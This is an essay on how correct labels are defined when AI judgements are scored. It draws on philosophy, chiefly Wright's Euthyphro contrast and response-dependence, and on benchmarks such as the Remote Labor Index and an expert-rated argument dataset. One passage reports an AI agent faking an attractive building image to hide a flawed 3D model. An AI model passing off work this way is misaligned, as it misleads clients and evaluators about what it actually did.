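# Substantive and trivial definitions of ground truth in the evaluation of AI judgements

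## How an answer is marked correct when no outside fact settles it

Evaluating an AI system means giving it a set of items and scoring its outputs, usually by how well they match labels, the answers recorded as correct. Calculation can supply the labels for arithmetic problems, but developers now also score AI systems on how well they judge the strength of an argument, the helpfulness of a reply or the quality of a report, where neither calculation nor measurement supplies a label. Someone has to define the correct label, and they usually define it as the output of some evaluator, which may be a person, group or model, real or imagined. The correct rating of an argument is then the one that an expert, or an accurate judge, would give it.

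Defining an argument's correct rating as the one an accurate judge would give is trivial if "an accurate judge" means only a judge who is right about how strong arguments are. The definition is then true, but it is compatible with any rating of any argument, and the same formula would be just as true of the beauty of paintings or the weight of stones. A substantive definition identifies the judge, for example by name or training, and specifies the judge's working conditions, without requiring that the judge be right. It therefore rules out some labels.

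Labels save experts' time. Huyen points out in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* that instead of checking every prediction of a fraud-detection model, fraud analysts can label a set of transactions, and developers can compare the model's predictions with those labels. When the outputs are free text, developers often use an AI judge, a language model that rates or grades items. Human and AI judges may both work from a rubric, a set of written instructions that defines what each score means. When several people rate the same items, researchers report inter-rater agreement, or how closely the ratings match.

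### Facts and verdicts

An independent ground truth is a fact that settles the correct label for an item and is not itself anyone's verdict on the item. Formal proof is the clearest example. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, putting it into a language in which a program can check every step. The program accepts or rejects the proof regardless of anyone's opinion of it. Events determine the labels for forecasts. A prediction of rain in Oslo on Friday is correct if it rains there that day, whatever other forecasters expected.

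A recorded label can be wrong. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a widely used dataset that labels mushrooms edible or poisonous based on a field guide. Its maker labelled mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous. Some of those labels may well be false, and a toxicologist could find out which.

In medicine, the evidence used to check a judgement may itself need expert judgement. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng notes in *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2* that a person who labels an X-ray for cancer may rely on a tissue biopsy, while the algorithm that learns from the label sees only the image. The biopsy is independent of anyone's reading of the X-ray, but someone has to interpret the biopsy too. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* describes test sets in which a panel decided the diagnosis. Three expert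 pathologists separately placed each breast biopsy in one of five categories, and where they were not unanimous, they reached a consensus by a modified Delphi method, a structured procedure for bringing experts' judgements together.

Högberg and colleagues conclude from a range of cases that every ground truth is a human construction. In one case, a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types reached 74% accuracy. When investigators regrouped the same pixels into 5 coarser classes and trained a new model, it reached 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on what the map is for. That seems correct, but it concerns the choice of question. Once the classes are defined, whether a patch of ground belongs to one of them need not depend on what any labeller thinks. The strength of an argument, however, remains a matter of judgement even when the question is fully spelled out,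 as do helpfulness and much of what people mean by good work. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) warns that disagreement in such tasks may reflect several coherent interpretations instead of error.

### The verdict and the standard

When researchers test an AI judge, they score its verdict on an item against somebody else's verdict on the same item, which they treat as the standard. The two verdicts are easy to confuse because both are opinions about the same thing.

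The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, contains both. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes its 240 freelance projects, each with a brief, input files and a human professional's finished work. An AI agent receives the brief and the files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they find the agent's work at least as good. The highest rate was 2.5% in October 2025. Eight months later it was 16%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

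The Center for AI Safety also tried AI judges in place of human evaluators. The Decoder reports that the AI judge's score was almost three times too high for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times too high for Opus 4.8, though it ranked the models correctly. "Too high" means higher than the human evaluators' score, so the result shows an error by the AI judge only if the human scores deserve to be the standard. In support of the human scores, the Center said that a fair assessment requires opening the files in the right professional software and operating it properly. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model remained flawed, which someone who looked only at the picture would miss.

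Comparing judges with one another does not remove the need for a standard. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) examines several automated ways of scoring customer-service agents and notes that disagreement statistics cannot show which verdict is correct. The researchers wanted a reference that depended on no evaluator, so they collected human labels and hid every automated evaluator's output from the annotators. The labels are usefully independent of the automated evaluators, but they still depend on the annotators' own judgement of whether the agent handled a customer's request correctly.

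### Evaluator, conditions, item

Most definitions of a correct label fit one pattern:

> The label of *x* is what evaluator *E* would output on *x* in conditions *C*.

Here *x* is the item, and *C* covers everything about how *E* works: what *E* knows, what instructions *E* follows, how long *E* takes, and whether *E* may talk to anyone. The score of an AI judge *J* depends on how far its output on *x* is from *E*'s.

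Ng's *We Iterate on Models. We Can Iterate on Evals, Too* (2025) offers a criterion for a good evaluation that fits the pattern. It concerns systems such as customer-service chatbots, where no single reply is the right one. If system A works significantly better than system B "according to a skilled human judge", the evaluation should give A a significantly higher score, and if the two have similar performance, their scores should be similar. An evaluation that breaks either rule is in "error", and the developers should adjust it. The item is a pair of systems and *E* is the skilled human judge. *C* is blank, since Ng doesn't specify how many conversations the judge reads or what the judge knows about the customers. Ng mentions the judge only in the first rule and refers just to performance in the second. Ng probably means the same standard in both, but the two are equivalent only if a system's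 performance is whatever a skilled judge finds it to be.

Mazeika and colleagues specify far more. Their *x* is the agent's work, shown alongside the brief and the professional's version. *E* is the majority of three evaluators. Under *C*, each evaluator has up to 20 minutes, writes a justification, and decides whether the agent's work falls short of, matches or exceeds the professional's. The researchers found in early trials that a detailed rubric for each project was often not enough, because work could satisfy every line and still fail professional standards, especially in design.

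Evaluators agreed on whether the work passed 94.4% of the time, which is close to what chance would produce because nearly everything failed in 2025. Two people who each rejected 97% of the projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. When evaluators compared one agent's work with another's and could also call a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance.

This benchmark has a rival candidate for *E*. The evaluators are instructed to adopt the perspective of a reasonable client, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the standard as quality that a paying client would accept. On that description, the label is what an imagined client would say, and the three evaluators are estimating it. Mazeika and colleagues seem to lean this way when they audit every agent's success to limit false positives, because a false positive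 is a mistaken verdict of success.

An employer can also be *E*. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that none met the group's standard for its own employees. An outsider might think that standard too strict, but could hardly claim that Epoch is wrong about what it requires of its staff.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

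A short philosophical argument makes it easier to see what is at stake. It comes from a collection of expert-rated critiques that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, put together. The argument is meant to show that one can infer an "ought" from an "is", that is, reach a moral conclusion from purely descriptive premises. In paraphrase:

1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
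2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

Premise 1 describes what somebody believes, and premise 2 describes how reliable those beliefs are. The conclusion is a moral claim, and it must be true if both premises are.

The first critique in the collection grants that the argument is valid but denies that it gets from "is" to "ought", because premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique from 0 to 1 under a shared rubric. Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld gave it 0.00 overall, and Linh Chi Nguyen gave it 0.05. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model of 2025, gave it 0.9. The experts and the model all gave it 1.00 for centrality, which measures how much the position depends on the claims under attack. They disagreed about whether the attack succeeded, with the experts giving 0.00, 0.00 and 0.10 for strength and the model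 giving 0.9.

The case for the low ratings rests on the difference between using a word and mentioning it. Premise 1 mentions a moral claim in reporting Aunt Dahlia's opinion, but does not make that claim. Someone who thinks there are no moral obligations can accept premise 1, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. The moral content is in premise 2. If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then whenever she believes that people ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim. Another critique in the collection makes this point, and the same three experts rated it 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00. They evidently agree with the first critique that the argument fails to derive an "ought" from an "is", but reject the reason it gives.

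Opus 4 comes close to drawing the distinction in its written reasoning when it describes premise 1 as "grammatically descriptive", but it then says the premise smuggles in moral content through the content of the belief, which it treats as a well-known fallacy. It never considers whether a report of a moral belief is itself a moral claim, and it restates premise 2 without examining it. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much.

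Whether a score of 0.00 or 0.9 is correct depends partly on the rubric and partly on the point about premise 1, which anyone can check by thinking it through. The rubric defines strength as the extent to which a critique refutes what it attacks, so a bad reason for a true conclusion earns nothing. A teacher who wanted to reward a student for sensing that something was wrong might use another scale and fairly give a higher score. Neither the rubric nor the point about premise 1 seems to decide between 0.00 and 0.05, and perhaps both scores are acceptable.

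### Two ways to read a rating

On the constitutive reading, the evaluator's output makes the label correct. The critique deserves a rating near zero because the three experts rated it near zero. If all three had been fooled and rated it 0.9, that rating would have been correct and Opus 4 would have been right. On the evidential reading, the evaluator's output is fallible evidence of a correct label that something else determines, in this case presumably the critique's failure to address the argument. If the experts had rated it 0.9, all three would have been wrong.

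The evidential reading is more natural for this critique, since the case against the critique doesn't depend on who rated it. Cooper and colleagues mostly follow that reading. When raters differed widely, they discussed the item, and in one test they were told to change a rating only for reasons about the argument itself, never merely because others disagreed. The terminology is less consistent, since Cooper and colleagues equate the experts' ratings with ground truth when defining one scoring formula but elsewhere treat the average of the final ratings as an approximation of it. In the follow-up, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026), Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues give 100 points to a model that replicates the human ratings perfectly, but they expect a model with maximally good ratings to score about 85. If the human ratings were what made a label correct, no model could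 do better than replicate them.

A defender of the constitutive reading can answer by changing *C*, perhaps so that the label is what the experts would say after a long discussion. A hasty first rating could then be wrong, although the final one could not. Some such choice is necessary anyway because, as Högberg and colleagues point out, the same radiologist may assess the same image differently on different occasions. If the radiologist's output makes the label correct, someone has to specify which output.

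The constitutive reading fits other cases well. Ng's company built systems to inspect products for damage, and in *AI Versus Human-Level Performance* Ng recalls that experts could not always agree whether a mark was "really a scratch". In the later letter, Ng proposes settling on a threshold. If everyone ignores scratches under 1 mm and counts those over 3 mm, the labellers can agree on a cutoff such as 1.5 mm. A scratch becomes significant at 1.5 mm because the labellers agreed on that figure, not because they discovered it, and they can then judge each scratch by measuring it.

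Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, extends this kind of view to diagnosis. Gitau holds that when two blood specialists disagree about whether a borderline cell is a plasma cell, neither is simply wrong, because correctness here is coherence with a professional standard that nobody has fully written down. But Gitau also warns that 94% accuracy against such labels does not mean that a system's outputs match clinical reality 94% of the time. The warning is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that correctness is only coherence, because it assumes a clinical reality that the labels can miss.

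The evidential reading also has a problem, because it is hard to say what the ratings are evidence of. For premise 1, one can point to what it is to report a belief. But another critique in the same collection attacks an argument for approval voting, a system in which voters may back as many candidates as they like, and four experts gave it overall ratings of 0.27, 0.29, 0.35 and 0.35. The experts plainly agree that the critique does some damage, but it is much less clear what fact about the critique their ratings estimate.

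## Defining the correct label as what an accurate evaluator would output

The four experts who rated the approval-voting critique might be estimating the rating that an accurate evaluator would give it. This is the same as saying that they are estimating how good the critique is, although it seems to add something by introducing an evaluator whose rating could differ from theirs.

### Why the definition is trivial

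Take strength, which the rubric scores from 0 to 1. Let *F*(*x*) be the strength of critique *x*, *E*(*x*) the rating that evaluator *E* outputs, and *L*(*x*) the correct label.

1. *L*(*x*) is what an accurate evaluator would output on *x*.
2. An evaluator is accurate about *x* if and only if the output matches the property, so that *E*(*x*) = *F*(*x*).
3. So *L*(*x*) = *F*(*x*).

Line 1 is the definition, and line 2 gives the meaning of "accurate". It follows, in line 3, that the correct label for strength is the strength, whatever that is. This result no longer depends on the evaluator or the conditions of evaluation. Someone who is accurate after ten seconds' thought gives the same rating as someone who is accurate after a year's, so there is no need to choose between those conditions.

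The three experts and Opus 4 disagreed sharply about the first Aunt Dahlia critique, but they could all accept line 1 without changing their ratings.

"Accurate" can also have the weaker sense of "usually right". Line 2 then fails, because an evaluator who is right about 95% of critiques may be wrong about this one. We can call a weather forecaster accurate based on a record of predictions checked against the weather. But compiling such a record for judgements of argument strength requires already having correct labels for some arguments, and those labels would need their own definition.

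### Three tests

A simple test for a trivial definition is to substitute another property and see whether the definition still holds. Defining the correct label as what an accurate evaluator would output works just as well for the beauty of a painting or the weight of a stone. Defining it as the average rating of four particular philosophers is somewhat plausible for arguments but not at all plausible for the weight of a stone.

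Lillehammer makes a similar point about response-dependent properties in *The Idea of a Normative Reason*. Things have these properties because of how suitable observers respond to them in favourable circumstances. But one can always define the favourable circumstances for detecting something as those in which people detect it. Everything then counts as response-dependent, and the term no longer distinguishes colours from anything else.

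A second test is whether the definition excludes any label that someone defends. One argument that Cooper and colleagues collected is that lack of money does not reduce a person's freedom, because only active interference by others can do that. According to one critique, this oddly implies that someone whose government removed their legs at birth is unfree to walk, while someone born without legs is free to. Emery Cooper rated the strength of this critique 0.30, Alexander Kastner and Linh Chi Nguyen each gave it 0.70, and Caspar Oesterheld gave it 0.83. After the raters had spent seven or eight hours in meetings about a test set of 52 critiques, this was one of three disagreements that were still large. Each rater could say that an accurate evaluator would agree with them, so the definition excludes none of these ratings, only ones like 7 that are already off the scale.

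Substantive definitions differ in which labels they count as errors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* uses a dataset in which annotators explained their labels and later judged whether their own explanations made sense. Under an individual standard, a label is an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejects their explanation. Two annotators can then give conflicting labels to the same item without either being wrong. If one correct label applies to everyone, at least one of them is wrong, even if both still stand by their explanations.

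The third test is whether one can identify the evaluator before knowing the right answer. Finding an accurate evaluator of the critique about freedom would require comparing people's ratings with the critique's actual strength, which is what the evaluator was supposed to provide. By contrast, anyone can identify Emery Cooper without having a view about freedom. *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004) explains the philosopher Crispin Wright's requirement that the conditions for judging not be "whatever it takes" conditions. This requirement rules out the same circularity.

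A definition can pass all three tests and still be wrong. Suppose we define the correct label as the output of someone who rates every critique 0.5. This definition passes because it fails when applied to weight, excludes most labels, and identifies its evaluator in advance, but nobody should use it.

### From "accurate" to four named people

Developers and researchers write that the label comes from a careful annotator, a skilled judge or a domain expert, and rarely use the phrase "accurate evaluator". These descriptions differ in how much they commit the writer to.

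| The label is what this evaluator would output | How to find the evaluator | Labels excluded |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate evaluator | Compare the output with the property | None |
| A perfect evaluator | Do the same for every item | None |
| A competent evaluator | Set a test of skill | None until someone sets the test |
| A careful evaluator | Observe how the person works | Those due to slips |
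| A fully informed evaluator | List what the person must know | Those due to ignorance of something on the list |
| An expert | Depends on the meaning of "expert" | None on one meaning, some on the other |
| Someone with a credential and ten years' practice | Consult records | Those that nobody so qualified would give |
| These four named people | Ask for them by name | Those that differ from their combined rating |

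Calling an evaluator "competent" adds almost nothing to the definition if competence at judging arguments means reaching the right verdict on them. Lillehammer similarly warns that an account of reasons for action becomes trivial if it credits people with sound reasoning only when they endorse the right ends. Defining competence by a test of skill avoids the problem, although someone has to decide which answers on the test are correct.

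"Careful" has some content because it describes how people work, and for certain tasks it is enough. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends "a single careful human annotator" for some objective features of an AI system's records. Whether text follows the rules of a data format, for example, is an objective feature, and a program can often check it. The main risk with such features is inattention. For subjective features, the guide recommends several raters because they often disagree and have biases.

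Care also affects judgements of arguments. Cooper and colleagues measured the distance between ratings as a weighted average of the differences in the rubric's scores. Emery Cooper's first ratings of the test set were 0.123 away from the group's final average. After Cooper double-checked most of them, and before seeing anyone else's, the distance was 0.077. So a definition that requires double-checking excludes some labels that a definition based on first ratings would accept. It still does not settle the correct label for the critique about freedom, where the disagreement was about how compelling an intuition was.

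If a "fully informed" evaluator's information includes the strength of the critique, the definition is trivial again. Otherwise, the choice of what information to include can change the label. For example, one position in the collection is that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critique of this position appeals to person-affecting views, on which an act can be wrong only if it is worse for somebody. Many people find these views intuitive, so the critique looks fairly strong at first sight, but a rater who also considers the known objections to them should give it a lower score. The raters tried to strike a balance between these two approaches and did not always agree on what it should be.

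Even if we name the four raters, the label depends on how we combine their ratings. For the critique about freedom, the mean of the four strength ratings is 0.63 and the median is 0.70. The label also depends on whether we use ratings from before or after discussion.

*Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) describes a view that goes beyond the last row of the table, "ground truth as whatever labelers label". Under this purely operational definition, the labels need not match anything outside the labelling. Such a definition can have plenty of content but no authority. In Lillehammer's example, something is a "Blip" if and only if the speaker wants to sit on it next Tuesday. This definition is easy to apply, but nobody would think that the speaker's wishes had any special claim to respect.

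Definitions lower in the table exclude more labels, but they can also be wrong about the property. The four named people, unlike an accurate evaluator, could misjudge an argument. Combining the two descriptions does not help, because if the label is what an *accurate* philosopher with ten years' practice would output, line 2 of the derivation still applies and the ten years make no difference to which label is correct.

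### Two meanings of "expert"

"Expert" can mean someone who gets the answers right, or someone with the relevant training, record and post. The two meanings make a bad argument look good:

1. The correct rating is the one that an expert would give.
2. Cooper, Oesterheld, Kastner and Nguyen are experts.
3. So the correct rating is the one that they would give.

The argument must use "expert" in the same sense throughout. If experts are people who get it right, premise 1 is certain, but premise 2 requires evidence that these four are right about the critique in question. They cannot all be right about the freedom critique if it has a single correct rating. If experts are people with a suitable background, premise 2 is easy to check, but premise 1 is a substantive claim about how well such people judge arguments, and it may be false.

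Descriptions of Cooper and colleagues' dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), differ in how much they claim about its raters. Epoch AI describes 1,461 critiques, each rated by "at least one domain expert". *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which uses 747 critiques to test small models, calls the source of the labels "a reference human rater". The second phrase is more cautious, because calling a rater a reference means only that other ratings are compared with theirs.

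The difference matters in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a report by the LMCA team on training an AI judge to match the ratings. One set of critiques kept out of training included 58 that were written by AI models and had an expert rating of 0.1 or less. The model scored 29% of these at 0.9 or higher before training and none of them that high afterwards. The team concludes that a relatively small amount of expert-rated data can produce "substantially better judges". The figures show this directly if "better" means closer to the expert, but if it means better at judging arguments, the expert's low ratings also have to be right. They probably were in most cases, since Cooper and colleagues found that disagreements near the ends of the scale usually involved clear considerations, whereas smaller disagreements in the middle sometimes had no concrete reason.

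DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) move between the two meanings more quickly in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, a study of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They compared five AI judges on seven metrics before any dental hygiene expert had graded the coach's answers. They write that only expert grading can show whether the judges' scores "track expert judgement". That is hard to dispute, since measuring agreement with experts requires the experts' grades. They also write that expert evaluation is still needed to determine whether the scores "reflect clinical correctness". Students and patients care about clinical correctness, but expert grades reveal it only to the extent that the experts are right.

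DeShong and colleagues warn that AI judges can agree with one another and still be inaccurate because they share a bias. In the final stage they propose, an AI judge passes if its agreement with experts is indistinguishable from the experts' agreement with one another. But the experts could share a bias too, and an error common to all of them would count in favour of an AI judge that also made it.

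Sometimes a single word, such as "considered", separates the two meanings. Högberg and colleagues quote a definition of ground truth from remote sensing that includes data that "is considered to be accurate and reliable". We can establish whether people consider data accurate without knowing whether the data are accurate. The definition doesn't say who must consider them accurate, and that omission can matter. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* observes that machine-generated labels are accepted as reliable largely because they come from a major company such as Google.

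### What a trivial definition can do

Trivial definitions still have uses, such as naming the target. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) defines ground truth as "the true value of the underlying concept" that an annotation is meant to measure. This definition does not help anyone find the true value. But the paper also describes how researchers treat expert annotations as ground truth, and how annotation teams treat agreement the same way. Someone who keeps the definition in mind will remember that both are substitutes that can be wrong.

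Telling raters to answer as an accurate evaluator would can also remind them to report the property rather than their taste. Cooper and colleagues' rubric does this in more detail, specifying that neither a critique's confidence nor its appeals to authority affect its strength. If a critique of dualism, the view that mind and matter are distinct, consists only of the claim that most philosophers reject dualism, its strength is 0. Instructions like these can work. In the test set, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was true still came to agree closely about its strength. The instructions worked less well for arguments that rest on an intuition, where, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge, the raters' own intuitions influenced the scores.

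A further use concerns probabilities. Suppose that the property is one that a critique either has or lacks, such as refuting its target. By definition, an accurate evaluator would say yes in exactly the cases where the critique refutes its target. The two statements are true together or false together, so anyone who sees this should give them the same probability:

> P(an accurate evaluator would say yes) = P(the property is present)

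An AI that is 90% confident that the first Aunt Dahlia critique fails should be 90% confident that an accurate evaluator would say so. If it gives one claim 90% and the other 60%, it has made a mistake, and one can see this without knowing anything about "is" and "ought".

The equation does not hold for real people. Suppose the AI is 90% confident that the critique fails, and expects a certain panel to reach the right verdict 80% of the time, whether or not the critique fails. Its probability that the panel will say the critique fails should then be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. This is lower than 90% because a good answer about the panel takes its expected mistakes into account. Developers who want the AI's opinion of the argument should therefore ask about an accurate evaluator, or simply about the argument.

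The definition resembles a well-known schema for truth: "*p*" is true if and only if *p*. For example, "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, but this can't be used to find out what colour snow is. On the deflationary view of truth, which Wright (1996) discusses, the word "true" is useful mainly because it lets people endorse claims without stating them, as when they say that everything someone said is true or refer to a claim by name and call it true. Premise 2 of the Aunt Dahlia argument uses the word in this way, which is why its moral content is easy to miss. "Label every critique as an accurate evaluator would" is similar, because it calls for the right label on each critique without stating any of the labels.

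Like the schema, the trivial definition is neutral about what makes a claim true. In his 1987 lecture *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism*, Wright treats it as a platitude that a statement's truth depends only on its content and the relevant state of the world. Realists add that human judgement plays no part in either, or at least none once people have settled what their words mean. Similarly, whether a rating of 0.7 is correct depends on what 0.7 means and on the relevant facts. Someone who holds the constitutive reading can count the evaluators' verdicts among those facts, while someone who holds the evidential reading can leave them out. Both can accept that the correct label is what an accurate evaluator would output.

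The definition assumes that there is an accurate output to give. Some critiques are so unclear that they have no definite content to assess, and raters following the rubric give these critiques 0.5 for correctness. That score is right because the rubric requires it, and without the rubric an accurate evaluator would have nothing to match. One of the scoring formulas ignores every score except clarity and overall quality when the human rater scores clarity below 0.5, partly because the other scores may not be meaningful. The phrase "the correct label" also assumes that only one output is accurate, although *Data Annotation as Measurement* cautions that a single ground truth may not exist.

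### Whether every correct definition is trivial

One might object that this complaint applies to every successful definition. A definition of strength is wrong if it picks out anything other than strength, but if it picks out exactly strength, it seems to amount to "strength is strength". This is the paradox of analysis, which the philosopher C. H. Langford put to G. E. Moore in 1942. It holds that an analysis is either false or trivial. 3:16 AM's *Note On Philosophical Perspectives By Wilfred Sellars (6)* gives the standard example that a vixen is a female fox. If both sides of a definition mean the same, it is hard to see how anyone could learn from it.

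One reply distinguishes properties from concepts. Being water and being H2O are the same property, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains, but a person can have the concept of water without the concept of H2O. A definition can therefore inform by presenting a familiar property in an unfamiliar way. "What an accurate evaluator of strength would output" hardly does this, because a person needs the concept of strength to understand it.

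Wilfrid Sellars replied, according to 3:16 AM's summary, that a good analysis makes explicit the role a concept plays in a rule-governed practice. On this view, the derivation above may well be informative about accuracy, because it makes explicit that people call evaluators accurate when their outputs match the property. It does not make explicit the rules for calling an argument "strong".

The paradox also depends on a broader sense of "trivial" than the one the three tests measure. "A vixen is a female fox" is true because of what its words mean, but it passes every test. It becomes false if "stone" replaces "vixen", it rules out the label "vixen" for a male fox even if someone defends that label, and one can check whether an animal is a female fox without first asking whether it is a vixen. Some definitions of this kind are informative enough to be wrong. Philosophers long defined knowledge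 as justified true belief, and many gave that up after Edmund Gettier described people whose justified beliefs were true only by luck. Nobody could find such a counterexample to the claim that knowledge is what an accurate judge of knowledge would call knowledge.

Cooper and colleagues' rubric contains a more informative definition of strength. A critique has strength *p* if it would reduce, by a fraction *p*, the confidence of someone who had found the attacked claims compelling. For a person who began fully confident, Emery Cooper's 0.30 for the critique about freedom means that confidence should fall to 0.70, while Oesterheld's 0.83 means that it should fall to 0.17. The definition also has disputable consequences, such as that adding a bad argument to a good critique will not normally make it weaker. But the rubric does not specify whose confidence counts. Actual readers may be stubborn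 or easily impressed. If the intended reader is instead one whose confidence falls by as much as the critique warrants, that reader is an accurate evaluator of its strength.

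## Philosophical tests for a definition in terms of best judgement

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others, but they disagree about why. Euthyphro thinks that acts are pious because the gods love them. Socrates thinks that the gods love them because they are pious, and that something else, such as the nature of the acts, makes them so. Both accept the same biconditional, a statement that one thing is true if and only if another is:

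> An act is pious if and only if the gods love it.

The question in Plato's *Euthyphro* also applies to definitions of labels. Suppose that a critique refutes its target if and only if a certain panel says so after a week's study. On the constitutive reading, the critique refutes its target because the panel says so, just as Euthyphro's definition makes acts pious because the gods love them. On the evidential reading, which matches Socrates's view, the panel says so because the critique refutes its target. Finding that the panel was right about a thousand critiques would not decide between the readings, since both predict that it would be right.

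Crispin Wright calls this the Euthyphro contrast and has proposed conditions for settling it one property at a time. These conditions test for more than triviality, because a definition can be informative and true and still leave open whether the verdicts make the labels correct.

### From the basic equation to the provisional equation

Wright replaces the gods with a subject *S*, their love with a judgement, and piety with any property *F*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the result, the basic equation, which one can write as follows:

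> *x* is *F* if and only if (if conditions *C* hold, then *S* judges that *x* is *F*).

The conditions are meant to exclude untrustworthy judgements. If *S* is colour-blind or the room is dim, *S* may call a green thing red, but that does not make it red.

A chameleon can be a counterexample to this equation. Suppose a red chameleon sits on a green carpet in a dark room. *S* needs light to judge its colour properly, but when the light comes on, the chameleon turns green to match the carpet. In the dark, the left side of the equation is true, because the chameleon is red, but the right side is false, because *S* would judge it green in good light. The equation fails because creating the conditions for a good judgement changes the colour that *S* is trying to judge. *S*'s eyesight is fine, and colour may still depend on how things look to people. The philosopher Mark Johnston calls this problem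 "altering".

Wright's repair is the provisional equation, which moves the conditions to the front:

> If *C* holds, then (*x* is *F* if and only if *S* judges that *x* is *F*).

With the light on, the chameleon is green and *S* judges it green, so the equation holds, but it no longer covers the chameleon in the dark. A developer who defined labels this way would also have to say what determines the labels of items that nobody has judged in the right conditions.

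### The four conditions

A provisional equation may be true because *S*'s judgements determine which things are *F*, or because they track it. Wright concludes that they determine it only if the equation meets four conditions:

1. **A priority.** Anyone who has the concept of *F* can know that the equation is true by reflection alone.
2. **Substantiality.** *C* describes definite circumstances and does not amount to "whatever it takes for *S* to be right".
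3. **Independence.** *C* does not presuppose any facts about which things are *F*.
4. **The extremal condition.** Nothing explains why the equation meets the other conditions better than the hypothesis that *S*'s judgements determine which things are *F*.

Piazza (2011), in *An Epistemology for the Platonist*, explains why it matters whether we can know a priori that best judgements match the facts. If people merely detect a property, their best judgements could have missed it if they had had worse senses or worse luck with their surroundings. They therefore have to check their own performance to find out that their judgements match the facts. If the judgements constitute the facts, no mismatch is possible, and reflection on the concept should be enough to show this.

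"Whatever it takes" clauses spoil the test because they make every equation a priori. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, gives the example that, in conditions conducive to judging shape correctly by sight, a thing is square if and only if it looks square to people who can identify shapes accurately by sight. This is a priori, but it doesn't follow that looking square makes a thing square. Yates suggests replacing such clauses with definite ones, such as "well illuminated and in plain view" and "statistically normal" observers, and asking whether the equation is still a priori. The equation for squares is not, although it may well be true.

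Independence rules out a less obvious kind of cheating. Suppose *C* required an object's colour to stay the same while *S* looks at it. The object would then have to have a colour before *S* reached a verdict, so something other than the verdict would have determined which colour it was.

The extremal condition is needed because of cases like pain. Anyone who has the concept of pain is in pain if and only if they judge that they are. This equation seems to be a priori, and its condition, having the concept of pain, is definite and presupposes nothing about who is in pain. But judging does not create the pain. The equation holds because people are directly aware of their pains and cannot easily miss them, which is a better explanation than Wright's.

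### Colour and the word "normal"

In Wright's conditions for judging colour, the surface is in full view, fairly still and not too far away, in light like that outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer's day. The observer knows which object is in question, attends to it, has normal eyesight and a clear head, understands the colour word, and has no doubts about any of this. These conditions are specific, and none concerns what colour the object is. According to Wright, anyone who has the concept of red can see that in such conditions a thing is red if and only if people judge it red. He thinks the best explanation is that their judgements determine which things are red, so colour passes his tests.

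Wright credits Johnston with the idea that such equations can be read in two directions, and traces the difference to the word "normal". Normal observers may be those whose eyes work as most people's eyes do most of the time, in which case a thing is red because of how most people respond to it. Or they may be those in whom nothing impedes the capacity to detect red, in which case redness is there to be detected and the equation is true whatever anyone's eyes are like. Colour passes the tests only on the first, statistical reading. The word "expert" can also be read in these two ways.

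The statistical reading might seem to make colours depend too much on observers, since tomatoes would presumably still be red if everyone went colour-blind tomorrow. Wright answers that the judgements that count are those of observers as they actually are, so it doesn't matter what people would say after such a change. Philosophers call this rigidification. Not everyone thinks colour needs it; Yates accepts that if surgery swapped red and green experiences in all of us, grass would become red. Someone defining a label can rigidify the definition in the same way as Wright by specifying raters as they were in, say, March 2026, so that later changes in taste don't affect the old labels.

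### Shape, intention and moral qualities

Shape fails the tests in two ways. A square table top looks like a trapezium from one side, so judging shape well requires looking from several positions. That takes time, so *C* must require that the object keep its shape while the observer moves, which violates independence. Wright suggests avoiding this by having many observers look from different angles at the same moment and taking the majority's verdict.

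The more serious problem is measurement. A thing is approximately square if a correct measurement would find roughly equal sides and roughly right angles. When looking and measuring conflict, we go by the measurement. As Wright puts it, "operational criteria dominate the visual". People learned from experience that careful looking usually agrees with measurement. Nobody could work this out from the concept of a square, so the equation is not a priori.

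With intention, the subject judges their own state of mind. Wright's equation is that, if *C* holds, *S* intends to go shopping if and only if *S* judges that they intend to. *C* requires that *S* have the relevant concepts, pay attention, and not be self-deceived. The last requirement is suspect because people can deceive themselves in indefinitely many ways, and ruling out all of them comes close to ruling out every way in which *S* could be wrong. The requirement then guarantees a correct judgement, so the equation no longer shows anything about what makes the judgement correct.

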